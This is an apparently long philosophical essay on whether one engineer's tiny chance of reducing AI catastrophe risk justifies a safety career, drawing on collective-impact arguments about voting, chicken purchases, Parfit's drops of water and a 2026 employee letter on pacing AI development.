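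Individual contributions can look even smaller in hindsight. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes five people who stand on a platform to rescue a hundred trapped miners, when four would have been enough. Together they saved the miners, but the rescue would still have succeeded if any one of them had stayed away. If the 1,000 safety workers succeed, they will probably be in the same position. There is a 9.99% chance that they succeed with at least one person to spare, and a 0.01% chance that they succeed with exactly the number they need. After most successes, every worker could correctly conclude that things would have gone just as well without them. But they can't know this when they choose a job, and each person's 800,000 expected lives saved come from the 0.01% chance that everyone's work is necessary.

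A LessWrong reader used similar reasoning to answer the charge that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging, in response to the story about God's coin in Thornley's *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (2026). The reader imagined a "bajillion" acts like handing over the wallet, each about as cheap, that together would be certain to send everyone to heaven. Someone who refused each act because its chance of success was tiny would refuse them all, and everyone would go to hell for the sake of a comparatively small sum.

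The reader granted that a person choosing a career controls only their own act, but thought 10,000 altruists would clearly want to live in a world where they all did the work and the risk fell. Given that concession, the reply shows only that a group whose members all ignore small chances will do badly by its own standards. An engineer still can't count the group's ten percentage points in favour of taking a safety job, only the 1 in 10,000 that depends on their own choice.

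### From nuclear reactors to chicken farms

Parfit regarded ignoring tiny chances as one of five common mistakes in "moral mathematics". He thought we can usually ignore a small chance, but not when it affects very many people or when people take it very many times. Suppose each component in a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, and engineers ignore risks of that size. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each, they would take the risk 100,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

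Other philosophers used the same reasoning against people who say that buying one chicken makes no difference to factory farming. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, quotes the main versions to criticise them. Peter Singer suggested in 1980 that the number of chicken farms might fall by one for every 10,000 people who became vegetarian. A new vegetarian would then have a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 100,000 birds a year, which Singer considered as good as saving ten for certain.

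Alastair Norcross gave a fuller calculation in 2004. He supposed that the average American consumer of chicken eats 25 birds a year, and that the industry breeds 250,000 fewer birds for each group of 10,000 people who give up chicken. One person who stops has a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing a group, so the expected reduction is 25 birds, the number that person would have eaten.

In 2011 Shelly Kagan argued that the shopper doesn't need to know the size of the group. If every *T*th purchase leads to an order for another *T* chickens, each purchase has a 1-in-*T* chance of causing *T* chickens to suffer, so the expected effect is one chicken suffering, whatever *T* is. On this view the expected effect of one act equals the average effect of all such acts. That claim is stronger than the sum of brackets supports, because the sum determines only the average.

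In 1984, Parfit thought that we sometimes have to appeal to what a group does together to explain why each member ought to act. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) called this a mistake. He now thought that each person should decide what to do by considering the expected effect of their own act, given what others are likely to do. One more act may have the same effect however many others act, a smaller effect as more people join, or no effect except at a threshold. On this later view, opponents of premise 2 have to show that one more AI safety worker has a worthwhile expected effect. What the whole field achieves is only evidence about that.

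### Voting

Elections are a good test of this reasoning because researchers know the threshold and have polls and past results. In *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, an EA Forum discussion of Thornley's post, one reader asked whether voting or searching for a breakthrough in cancer treatment is a Pascal's mugging. Another replied that neither was a good comparison with AI safety. They argued that a vote helps maintain democracy even if it doesn't change the result, because democracy works properly only if most people vote. They added that cancer researchers make breakthroughs every year, whereas in AI safety it is harder to make a difference and to know whether you have. These are fair points about AI safety, but they leave open whether the chance of changing an election is enough by itself to justify voting.

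That chance is small, but not absurdly small. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated a voter's chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election, using polls from the week before. For each state, they multiplied the probability that the winner would need that state by the probability that its vote would be tied in that case. The chance was about one in 60 million on average, and about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado. Since about 131 million people voted, even the average chance was higher than one divided by the number of voters.

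A chance of one in 10 million is a tenth as large as one microdoom, so the logarithmic model's estimate for a safety career, 16 microdooms, is 160 times as high. Hazem's published estimate, about one in 26 million, lies between the average voter's chance of deciding a presidential election and a New Mexican voter's. A career is a far greater commitment than a trip to a polling station, but human survival also matters far more than which of two candidates becomes president.

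Parfit had worked out when such a chance is worth taking. He used an estimate of one in 100 million for a voter in a large marginal state, and a population of 200 million. If the benefit of electing the better candidate to the average American would be slightly more than half the burden of voting, the expected benefit to the country exceeds that burden. Parfit thought one must be "pretty cynical" to doubt that this is often true. The calculation applies to an altruist, since the expected benefit to the voter alone is negligible.

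The philosopher Jason Brennan reached a very different result. He imagined an election with about 122 million voters, each with a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. He calculated that a vote for that candidate would be worth $4.77 × 10^−2650, thousands of orders of magnitude less than a penny.

Zach Barnett's *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020) explains where this number comes from. Brennan's model treats each vote as an independent toss of a coin whose bias everyone knows. With 122 million tosses, the result nearly always falls within a hundredth of a percentage point of 50.5%, so an upset is practically impossible. No real forecaster can predict an election that precisely.

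Barnett therefore starts from the chance of an upset. Suppose that you have a million fellow citizens who will all vote, and that the underdog has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett makes two assumptions:

- If the leading candidate fails to get a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent.
- She is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as to get any particular smaller share.

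The first assumption implies at least a 5% chance that the leader gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible vote counts. The second assumption implies that a tie is at least as likely as any other count in the range, so its probability is at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or one in a million. More generally, if the underdog's chance of winning is *u* and there are N citizens, the chance of casting a decisive vote is at least 10*u*/N.

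The first assumption fits the evidence well. In US Senate races from 2010 to 2018, Barnett found 12 in which the leader in the polls lost, and in 11 of them the margin was no more than ten points. A decisive vote only makes or breaks a tie, so Barnett counts it as half a victory. With a 1-in-N chance of being decisive, voting is worthwhile for an altruist if electing the better candidate would benefit citizens, on average, by more than twice what the voter gives up to vote.

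Toby Ord's essay *Casting the decisive vote* similarly concludes that, unless the result is practically certain beforehand, a voter's chance of being decisive can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, a published reply to Barnett, agrees that philosophers dismissed this reason to vote far too hastily, but disputes one of Barnett's key premises. In a comment on the blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Andrew Gelman also thought that voting was rational, though not for everyone, in high-stakes elections that people expect to be close.

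Some critics of voting object instead that voters often can't tell which candidate is better. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell points out in his blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that this objection doesn't depend on the size of the chance, since it would apply with much the same force to someone whose vote was certain to decide the election. The equivalent in AI safety is the worry that a person's work will do more harm than good.

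### The T-shirt seller

Brennan's result would be correct if voters knew the outcome that precisely. Budolfson describes a case in which a shopper does have that kind of knowledge. Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the beginning of each month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 of them every month, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. Otherwise he will print 20,000 again.

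A purchase could therefore cause Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts, but only if exactly 18,000 other people bought one that month. Kagan's reasoning requires the expected effect to be one extra shirt, so the chance of exactly 18,000 other sales would have to be one in 5,000, but it is much lower. If monthly sales follow a normal distribution around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance is about one in 80 billion, so buying a shirt adds less than a ten-millionth of a shirt to Richard's expected output.

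Budolfson thinks many real cases are like this. A supermarket or wholesaler can sell surplus meat to a dog-food plant, and many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, regardless of small changes in the price of beef. Someone who turns off the lights at home reduces the load on the power grid by too little for the power station to register. Every stage of a supply chain has some slack, which buffers the farm from one shopper's choices. Budolfson therefore argues that even if a million purchases have a large effect, we can't infer that one purchase has a millionth of that effect in expectation.

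His critics accept the verdict about Richard but deny that shoppers usually know so much. Brian Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), points out that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and finds it plausible that crossing one then has a correspondingly larger effect. A shopper who knows only that buffers exist can't tell that a purchase makes almost no expected difference. That would take detailed evidence about both where the thresholds are and how many chickens other people will buy. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could roughly locate the thresholds, especially over the long run, when a rancher with lower profits may keep fewer cattle or switch to sheep.

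Hedden notes that voting is closer to the T-shirt case in this respect, because citizens can tell from polls and the voting rule roughly how far they are from the threshold. In a very one-sided race, the chance of deciding the result may be too small to bother with.

Chappell adds that distant thresholds stay distant only if other people behave predictably. Someone considering eating less meat for moral reasons should be unsure how many others will soon do the same. Chappell has also suggested comparing the number of people needed to overcome the buffers with the number willing to try. If too few are willing, they would fail even if they all acted, so one person who doesn't join isn't undermining anything. If enough are willing, nobody has good reason to be confident that the buffers will hold.

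In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) calculate the effect of this uncertainty. They cite an economic estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. Production may rise in sudden jumps separated by long flat stretches, but a shopper doesn't know how close total purchases will be to the next jump. Suppose the shopper expects Americans to eat about 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Averaging over the possible totals smooths out the jumps, so buying one chicken raises expected production by at least 0.68 chickens.

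They also answer the objection that a signal from one shopper will get lost on its way to the farm. If shops sent their orders by carrier pigeon and only one pigeon in ten arrived, the expected effect of one purchase would fall by 90%, but so would the effect of a million purchases. The evidence shows that large changes in demand do reach the farms, so the chance that a small change gets lost can't be high enough to make its *expected* effect negligible.

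Even in an invented case much like Richard's, the effect can be larger than it looks. Andrew Chignell imagined a restaurant chain whose monthly order of a million chickens hadn't changed in ten years. Isaacs and colleagues calculate that buying one chicken's worth of its sandwiches would still lead to more than 0.08 extra chickens. The estimate for Richard is also sensitive to its assumptions. If there is a 1% chance that something unusual happens next month, so that sales could be anything up to 50,000, the expected effect of buying a shirt rises to a thousandth of a shirt. That is still far less than one shirt, as Budolfson would insist, but more than 16,000 times the earlier figure.

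Hedden concedes that reasoning about expected effects cannot cover every case. In one such case, infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven, but if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. No single flip can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each person's expected effect is zero even though the group determines the outcome. The sum of brackets doesn't work here because it needs a finite number of steps. It does apply to AI safety, which will only ever have finitely many workers.

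### Drops too small to notice

In the examples so far, one act has a small chance of making a large difference. Parfit uses his Drops of Water example, about thirsty men and a water-cart, to ask whether an act can matter if its effect is certain but too small to notice.

Parfit imagines 1,000 thirsty men and 1,000 people who each have a pint of water to pour into a supply that the men will share equally. After 100 people have poured in their pints, each man will get a tenth of a pint, and he couldn't notice an extra thousandth. If relief that nobody can notice is no relief, the next pint does nothing for the men's thirst, and neither does any later pint, up to the thousandth. It would follow that a man who drinks a whole pint is no less thirsty than one who drinks a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that a pain can become slightly less bad even if the sufferer can't notice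 the change.

Nefsky disagrees. A small change in the *cause* of a harm, she argues in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, need not change the harm. One more drive might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making the effects of the rising sea any worse. By the same reasoning, an extra drop could change how much a man drinks without changing how much he suffers. (Nefsky does think people should add their pints, but for a reason that doesn't depend on making a difference.)

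Hedden sides with Parfit. If each state in a series is exactly as painful as the one before, the last must be exactly as painful as the first. Since a pint does relieve thirst, the pain must change somewhere in the series, even if nobody can tell where. The sufferer may fail to detect a real difference, much as a thermometer can give the same reading for two slightly different temperatures. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy similarly argued in 1997 that someone who can't tell two levels of pain apart in a single comparison may still report the higher one as worse slightly more often over many trials.

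Hedden acknowledges a gap in his argument. Two outcomes may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. A musician's life and a lawyer's life might be an example. If outcomes can be on a par, a long series of steps could lead from a good outcome to a bad one without any step making things worse. Hedden thinks that, under a suitable theory of choice, people should still do their part in most such cases.

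AI risk largely avoids this dispute because a safety worker changes a probability. If 1,000 people's work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 24%, their individual changes add up to that drop, so some of them must have lowered it, whether or not anybody could notice. One might object that there is no exact probability to lower. Isaacs and colleagues answer the corresponding objection about chickens by saying that even if no exact figure is right, every reasonable way of making it exact can still give a result well above zero.

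Nefsky's second objection does carry over. She compares two drivers in a collective-impact case, where many acts matter together but no single one seems to. Ms. Lavish drives her large car for fun every Sunday and emits a great deal in other ways. Ms. Green lives very frugally but occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions and the same pleasure as one of Lavish's, the two trips have the same expected value. A theory based only on expected value must then permit both or forbid both. Nefsky finds it implausible that Lavish does nothing wrong, and just as implausible that Green may never take her trip.

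The same problem arises with careers. Another year of safety work could have the same expected effect whether the person doing it has already given ten years to the field or none. If a calculation of expected effect obliges the newcomer to do that year, it also obliges the veteran, provided the sacrifice is the same. But Nefsky's objection is about what people are obliged to do, while Premise 2 is that there is no weighty reason to act. Nefsky allows that even Green may have some reason to stay at home.

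### What someone would have to know about AI safety

A person could treat AI safety like Richard's T-shirts only if they knew roughly how much work is enough to prevent catastrophe, roughly how much others will do, and that the two amounts are far apart. The logarithmic model represents the case where they don't know. Its formula follows from assuming a 20% chance that a field of up to 100,000 people could avert the catastrophe, with the number needed equally likely to fall within any doubling, such as 1,000 to 2,000 or 10,000 to 20,000. The 16 microdooms for the next recruit are then the chance that a field of 1,100 is exactly one person short of the number needed.

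Someone might think the threshold is far above anything the field will reach, perhaps because making advanced AI safe would take a million researchers or is impossible. That view depends on how much the field will grow as well as how hard the problem is, and the 2025 tally was nearly three times the 2022 tally. Or they might think others will do more than enough, for instance because companies will make their systems safe as a normal part of business. Parfit considered a case like this, in which the water-cart is already full when you arrive, so you have no reason to add your pint because it would only make another pint overflow.

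Both beliefs are possible, but the evidence for them is much weaker than a shopkeeper's sales records. Nobody has an exact count of the field, let alone a measurement of what doubling it would achieve. To bring the 16 microdooms down to the New Mexico voter's one chance in 10 million, a person would have to be more than 99% sure that the outcome is already settled one way or the other. (The pre-emption cases that Venkatesh describes are an exception, since there the location of the threshold doesn't matter.)

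AI safety also has buffers. A company may ignore a new safety technique because it costs too much or slows a product down, so most researchers' results may never reach a deployed system. But the reply about carrier pigeons applies here too. If companies ignore nine-tenths of what safety researchers produce, the field achieves a tenth of what it otherwise would, and each researcher's average contribution shrinks by the same proportion. Someone who believes the field matters therefore can't use this kind of buffer to dismiss only their own contribution.

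Hedden mentions that a person could be far from the threshold without knowing where it is if the threshold moves as contributions change. Richard might raise his print run whenever demand grew, so that he never came close to running out. AI companies could behave similarly. If they accept a fixed level of danger, better safety tools may lead them to release more powerful systems sooner, leaving the risk unchanged. This would support premise 2 even if nobody knew how many researchers are enough. But the field's whole output would then be as ineffective as one person's, and someone who used this argument to justify an ordinary job could hardly justify donating to an organisation that funds the same work.

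## What follows if everyone reasoned this way

Someone might accept that their own expected effect is too small to matter and still worry that if everyone able to work on AI safety reasoned the same way, nobody would do the work. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives any one person a reason to act, since each person chooses only for themselves.

### The generalisation test

The best-known version of the test is Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law. It permits you to act on a maxim, the principle behind your action, only if you can will without contradiction that everyone act on it. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, distinguishes two ways a maxim can fail. It involves a contradiction in conception if nobody could act on it successfully in a world where everyone had it. It involves a contradiction of the will if willing that world conflicts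 with something else a rational agent must will.

The maxim "I will take the job I like best and rely on others to deal with AI risk" fails at the first stage, because if everyone able to help adopted it, there would be no others to rely on. The maxim "I will take the well-paid job and pay someone else to do the safety work" fails there too, because nobody would be left to do that work.

But the engineer can reword the maxim as "I will take the job I like best", which everyone could act on at once. Some people like AI safety work best, so the field would still contain those already drawn there by pleasure and pay, but only them. The maxim then passes only if the engineer can will a world that depends on those people alone. In the example of the thirsty men, Nefsky finds that "keep my pint for myself" passes this stage, because the person with the pint isn't thirsty and loses nothing if the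 cart stays empty. The engineer, however, would die in an AI catastrophe too. If the people who like safety work best are too few to prevent it, the engineer can hardly will that nobody else join them.

Nefsky considers a broader maxim, "refrain from helping those in need", which Kant rejected. It applies to the engineer only if safety work would help, which "it won't make a difference" seems to deny. Nefsky concludes that the Kantian test can't be used to answer this objection until someone has shown that the act isn't superfluous. This problem matters less for AI safety than for the thirsty men, because someone who puts their chance of averting the catastrophe at one in 60,000 has admitted that the work might help.

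Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, so they don't need to look for contradictions. In Brad Hooker's version, the right rules are roughly those with the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised them, taking into account the burden of teaching them. A generation that learned to ignore any danger that one person could do little about would neglect epidemics and climate change as well as AI. A rule of doing one's part would have better results, even if a few enthusiasts would work on these dangers without it.

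The obvious reply is that not everyone will reason this way. In Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, the bombardier Yossarian wants to stop risking his life, and an officer asks him what would happen if everybody on their side felt the same. Yossarian answers that he would then be a fool to feel any other way. An engineer can similarly say that one more person changes little if plenty already work on AI safety, and that one person can't do the work alone if nobody else does. A rule consequentialist has to explain why you should follow a rule that would be best if others followed it, when you know they don't.

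### Why the test does not forbid dentistry

The generalisation test must be worded wrongly, because it seems to forbid dentistry, which is obviously permissible. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food. The test would forbid AI safety work for the same reason.

Real dentists act on something closer to "become a dentist if I would be good at it, I want to, and people need more dentists". Everyone could follow this rule without causing a famine, because most people would make poor dentists or want to do something else, and the need would disappear once there were enough.

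The engineer could add a condition of the same kind: "take the job I like best, provided that enough other people are working on AI safety". That passes, but the engineer then has to find out whether enough people are. The small-impact argument has no such condition, because it depends only on one person's chance of changing the outcome, which stays small however few people do the work. In the logarithmic model, if only one person in the world worked on AI safety, a second would lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points. The second person could say, with 98.8% confidence, that joining would change nothing. If that counts as "almost certainly", the argument excuses even the second person from responding to the shortage, whereas a shortage of dentists gives people more reason to become dentists.

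A better rule is that people who are well suited to AI safety work and willing to do it should do it, as long as the field needs more people. The "well suited" condition lets dentists and farmers keep their jobs. "Willing" is harder to interpret. If it means that a person would like safety work at least as much as any other job, no one has to do anything they wouldn't have done anyway. Without the word, the rule would require some people to take jobs that make them miserable. Rule consequentialists have reason to prefer a reading in between, since people tend to work badly in jobs they hate and a very demanding rule would be hard to teach. On that reading, a willing person accepts ordinary drawbacks such as a lower salary or a commute. An engineer who merely dislikes offices might count as willing, but one who cares for a sick parent at home might not.

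So the generalisation test gives grounds for rejecting premise 2 but may still permit the engineer's choice of job. It also has a weakness that David Lyons identified in 1965. If a rule may mention every relevant circumstance, someone can write "stay out of the field when 1,100 people are already in it and one more would achieve nothing". Generalising that rule does no harm, because it applies only where one more person would achieve nothing. Once the rule includes every relevant circumstance, the test gives the same answers as asking what effect one act has. To get different answers, its defenders have to explain why some true details don't belong in the rule.

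### If similar people choose alike

Yossarian treats other people's choices as having nothing to do with his own. Douglas Hofstadter questioned this assumption in *Scientific American* in 1983, after sending 20 friends a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied to their pairings with all 19 others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each, two defectors would get $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator would get $5 while the cooperator got nothing. A player earned more by defecting, whatever the others did.

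Hofstadter argued that 20 equally rational people facing the same problem must reach the same answer. Either everyone cooperates and earns $57 each, or everyone defects and earns $19 each, so he concluded that a rational player cooperates. He called this reasoning superrationality. When he sent the problem to 20 friends, 14 defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Even thoughtful people who have read the same letter may choose differently.

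The argument can work even if similar people don't all choose as you do, as long as your choice is some evidence of what they will do. Two theories of rational choice differ on whether such evidence should count. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act, while causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. They differ when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause.

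Suppose that 1,000 other engineers share your background and face the same choice. Each one who takes a safety job averts 0.01 microdooms, the lowest published estimate. The other engineers will never hear what you did, but you expect 300 of them to take safety jobs if you do and 200 if you don't, because your choice is evidence of how people like you choose.

A causal decision theorist says that the number of other recruits will be the same whatever you do, so you add 0.01 microdooms, or 80 expected lives. An evidential decision theorist compares 301 recruits with 200. The difference is 1.01 microdooms, or 8,080 lives. If *m* is one person's effect, *N* the number of similar people, and *d* the difference your choice makes to the share you expect to join, the evidential figure is:

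*m* × (1 + *N* × *d*)

When *d* is zero, the two theories agree. In the example, the evidential reasoner's chance rises from well below one in a million to just above it, which matters to anyone who ignores chances smaller than that. It matters less to someone who compares benefits with sacrifices impartially, because counting the hundred extra recruits also means counting what they give up, and the benefit per sacrifice is still 80 lives.

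In a standard counterexample to evidential decision theory, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Declining a cigarette would be good news about your genes but wouldn't protect you from cancer, yet the theory seems to recommend declining. Taking a safety job because it would be good news about other engineers looks like the same mistake. Evidential theorists often reply that a person who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the gene by smoking. But this reply also weakens the evidential case for taking the safety job, because an engineer who knows how strongly the arguments for safety work move them already has most of the available evidence about similar people. The final decision may add very little, so *d* may be close to zero.

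The evidential theory looks better when the other player is an exact copy of you, who will do whatever you do. Engineers are not exact copies of one another, and most of them have probably never considered the small-impact argument. The case for acting on correlated choices is therefore much weaker for someone choosing a career than for Hofstadter's idealised players.

Superrational people don't all have to do the same thing, either. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, one of 20 people can win a fortune, but only if exactly one of them sends a telegram. If they all reason alike and can't communicate, each should send one with a probability of one in 20, which produces exactly one telegram about 38% of the time. People who reason alike about careers could likewise adopt a policy under which only some of them go into AI safety.

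### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky answers premise 2 in *The Problem of Collective Impact* by arguing that an individual act can do something useful towards an outcome without making a difference to it, and that voters already partly recognise this. Many people who wanted Hillary Clinton to win the US presidency thought their vote made some progress towards that goal, without imagining that it would decide the election.

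Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that an act can help in this sense only if, when you act, the outcome could still fail to occur at least partly because too few people act that way, and could still occur at least partly because enough do. Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, uses one of Nefsky's examples to explain what this excludes. A driver has paid a parking meter until six o'clock, when parking becomes free, but puts in more money anyway. The police later see a time past six on the meter and leave no ticket. The extra money is part of the reason they leave no ticket, but it was superfluous because the driver was never going to get a ticket for lack of it.

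AI safety work passes the test if it is still open whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and if too little safety work might be part of the reason it does. A safety engineer could then help even if there is no chance that their own contribution will decide the outcome. Nefsky thinks the reason to help is stronger when more is at stake, when the contribution is larger, and probably when the outcome is closer to 50–50.

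The resulting obligation is what Kant called an imperfect duty. It requires people to help enough of the time, but not on every occasion. A veteran of the field may therefore have done enough even if a newcomer has not.

Other philosophers think that taking part in a group that does good is itself a reason to act, whether or not your part helps. Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren hold that you participate if you add to the quantity through which the group has its effect, such as the water in the cart. Nefsky gives a counterexample in which a vending machine sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two starving hikers have no money, but one passer-by has $5, another has $10, and a third has a quarter. The first two passers-by can buy three bars with their $15, and adding the quarter would still buy only three. The third person's coin would add to the money, but it is hard to see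 any moral reason to put it in.

On the participation view, a drop of water is also as good as a pint, since either adds to the cart. You also have the same reason to pour when a reliable machine will fill the cart whatever anyone does. Nefsky therefore argues that participation matters only if the contribution could help. By this argument, joining an AI safety discussion group or putting a slogan on a profile page doesn't fulfill an obligation to reduce the risk just because it makes someone part of the movement.

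Fanciullo doubts that helping can explain your reason to contribute either. In one of his cases, 9,999 machines replace the other people with pints, and each machine is as likely to release its water as a person would have been. Nefsky's condition refers to too few *acts*, and machines don't act. The account therefore implies that you have a reason to add your pint alongside people but none alongside machines, even if everyone else on Earth will die of thirst without enough water. Counting water instead of acts would create a problem in another case, where a single machine will release either 9,999 pints or nothing. The account would then imply that you should add your own pint, which looks pointless whether or not the machine releases its water.

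Fanciullo also imagines people who don't care about the thirsty men but may slip on a wet floor and spill their pints into the cart by accident. This case meets Nefsky's conditions, yet Fanciullo finds the reason to contribute weaker than it would be alongside altruists. He tentatively suggests that what matters is whether enough others are willing to contribute if enough people do. One could resist the intuition, because somebody who cares about the thirsty men should want water in the cart however it gets there.

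Asker's criticism is more damaging to the case against premise 2. Nefsky rejects expected-value accounts partly because the reasons they supply can be too weak to outweigh a small inconvenience. Asker argues that reasons to help have the same defect when other factors will mostly settle the outcome, or when too few people are likely to act in time. If AI risk depends mainly on a few governments and company heads, that largely explains both why an engineer's expected effect is small and why their reason to help is weak.

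Asker also raises the problem of which *type* of act has to be numerous enough. "Adding water" covers both a pint and a drop, and there is no principled point at which an amount becomes too small to count. Careers pose the same problem, since the type could be a working life, a year, or a weekend. Asker grants that the problem is much less serious if larger contributions give stronger reasons, and regards helping as a partial solution. The appeal to helping adds little for someone who already accepts the expected-value reason for safety work. It does give a reason to someone who thinks they have no chance of making the difference, but perhaps not the *weighty* one that premise 2 denies.

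### Leaving the work to others

A person who leaves AI safety to others may also be treating them unfairly. Nefsky discusses Garrett Cullity's argument that if a group ought to achieve something and some members are working on it, a member who stands by is relying on them while making an exception of themselves. Cullity thinks this doesn't apply until someone has started, because before then there is nobody to take advantage of. People have been working on AI safety for years, so the engineer can't use that excuse.

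Glover accepted the complaint only in some cases. If eight people need to get a car up a hill and six are enough to push it, two who stand by make the others push harder. But if you don't vote, other voters don't have to do any more. Safety work is probably somewhere in between, since a team with an unfilled post may have to work longer hours or may get less done.

Nefsky's more basic objection is that a contribution can count as participation, or as a fair share, only if it could help. Suppose one of the people by the car has the strength of a two-year-old, so that his pushing neither moves the car faster nor spares anyone else effort. Pushing can't be his fair share of the work, because it isn't any share of the work.

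Free-riding is a narrower charge, because it applies only to someone who also enjoys the benefit. Nefsky's example is a passenger who sneaks onto the subway while others pay. The person who withholds a pint from the thirsty men is not free-riding, since only the men stood to benefit from the water. The engineer is more like the passenger, because if safety researchers prevent human extinction, the engineer survives too.

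But the researchers also benefit from farmers, nurses and dentists, and nobody can contribute to everything they benefit from. Robert Nozick argued that enjoying a public entertainment system your neighbours set up doesn't oblige you to spend a day running it. Many safety researchers also earn good salaries and like their work, so it would be odd to say that everyone else is living off their sacrifice. The charge is most convincing against someone who thinks AI risk is the most urgent problem, could work on it without giving up much, and leaves it to people who have to give up just as much.

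### One more name on a letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported more than 1,100 signers on 28 July. As The Decoder pointed out, the signers asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. They said that competitive pressure discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

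The signers reason that one company that held back would not stop the race, which is much the same premise as that of the small-impact argument. They conclude that the companies need a way to act together, not that each may do as it likes.

An employee might agree with the statement but see Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist on the list and think one more name is pointless. If everyone who agreed had reasoned this way, there would have been no list. As with dentistry, the rule needs careful wording. "Every employee should sign" would make signatures worthless as evidence of what employees think, but "sign if you agree" would not. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, gives that reason for signing.

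People can agree with the request without being enthusiastic about it. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the signatures and comments, includes a comment from Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good. Sawyer signed anyway, reasoning that any attempt would go better if it were carefully planned than if it were a reaction to a crisis.

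Estimating the effect of correlated choices requires knowing how many people had not signed. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of 1,095 signers among about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, or roughly 4%. If the hesitant employee's signature were evidence that 0.1% of the roughly 25,000 who had not signed would also do so, an evidential decision theorist would count about 25 additional signatures. A causal decision theorist would count only the employee's own signature and any others it prompted. The Decoder observes that the signers disagree with one another, so even they may not have reasoned alike.

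Some signers had a causal reason to want their names on the list. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted to help establish common knowledge, where people know something and also know that the others know it. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, in China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. This fits Fanciullo's suggestion about willingness, since someone who would support a slowdown only if others did has more reason to act after learning that they would. An anonymous signature, which 267 of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy chose, adds to the count but gives colleagues less information.

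For Nefsky, a signature helps if the government might fail to act partly because too few employees asked. One reader of thezvi's post doubted that the letter would change US policy, and compared the signers to physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little political influence. If the government has already settled on its answer, another signature doesn't help. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said that credible public signals give them cover to act. Even then, Asker's point applies, because one name among more than a thousand is a small part of a decision that depends on much else.

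The employee is closer to a free-rider than the engineer is, because colleagues with the same reasons to hesitate have already signed, and the employee wants what they asked for. This fairness complaint still depends on whether another name could help, but even a slight chance may be enough when signing takes a few minutes. It might also cause some awkwardness at work, although both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. A reason that weak would not justify giving up a large part of one's salary for decades, so an employee could sign for any of these reasons and still not know whether to change jobs.

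## How much weight one's own preferences may carry

People give up far more when they change jobs than when they sign a letter. Under Premise 3, someone may choose a job by preference and pay if AI risk gives them no weighty reason to favor one job over another. This premise can be understood in two ways.

They may mean that preferences can decide *because nothing else is at stake*. They then need premise 2, which one person's small chance of making a difference isn't enough to establish. They would also need, for example, serious doubt about whether safety work helps or harms, or near-certainty that an equally good candidate would take the job.

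Or they may mean that people can choose by preference even when a great deal is at stake, because they are entitled to run their own lives. That claim doesn't depend on the small-impact argument, but anyone who makes it has to explain how far people may favour themselves.

### How much a person has to give up

Peter Singer thinks people should favour themselves very little while others are dying. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) argues that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even though their clothes will get muddy. The same duty holds if the child is far away or if other people could help just as easily. Singer concludes that, as long as there are famines and similar disasters, we ought to work full time to relieve the suffering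 they cause, though he allows that exhausted people help less.

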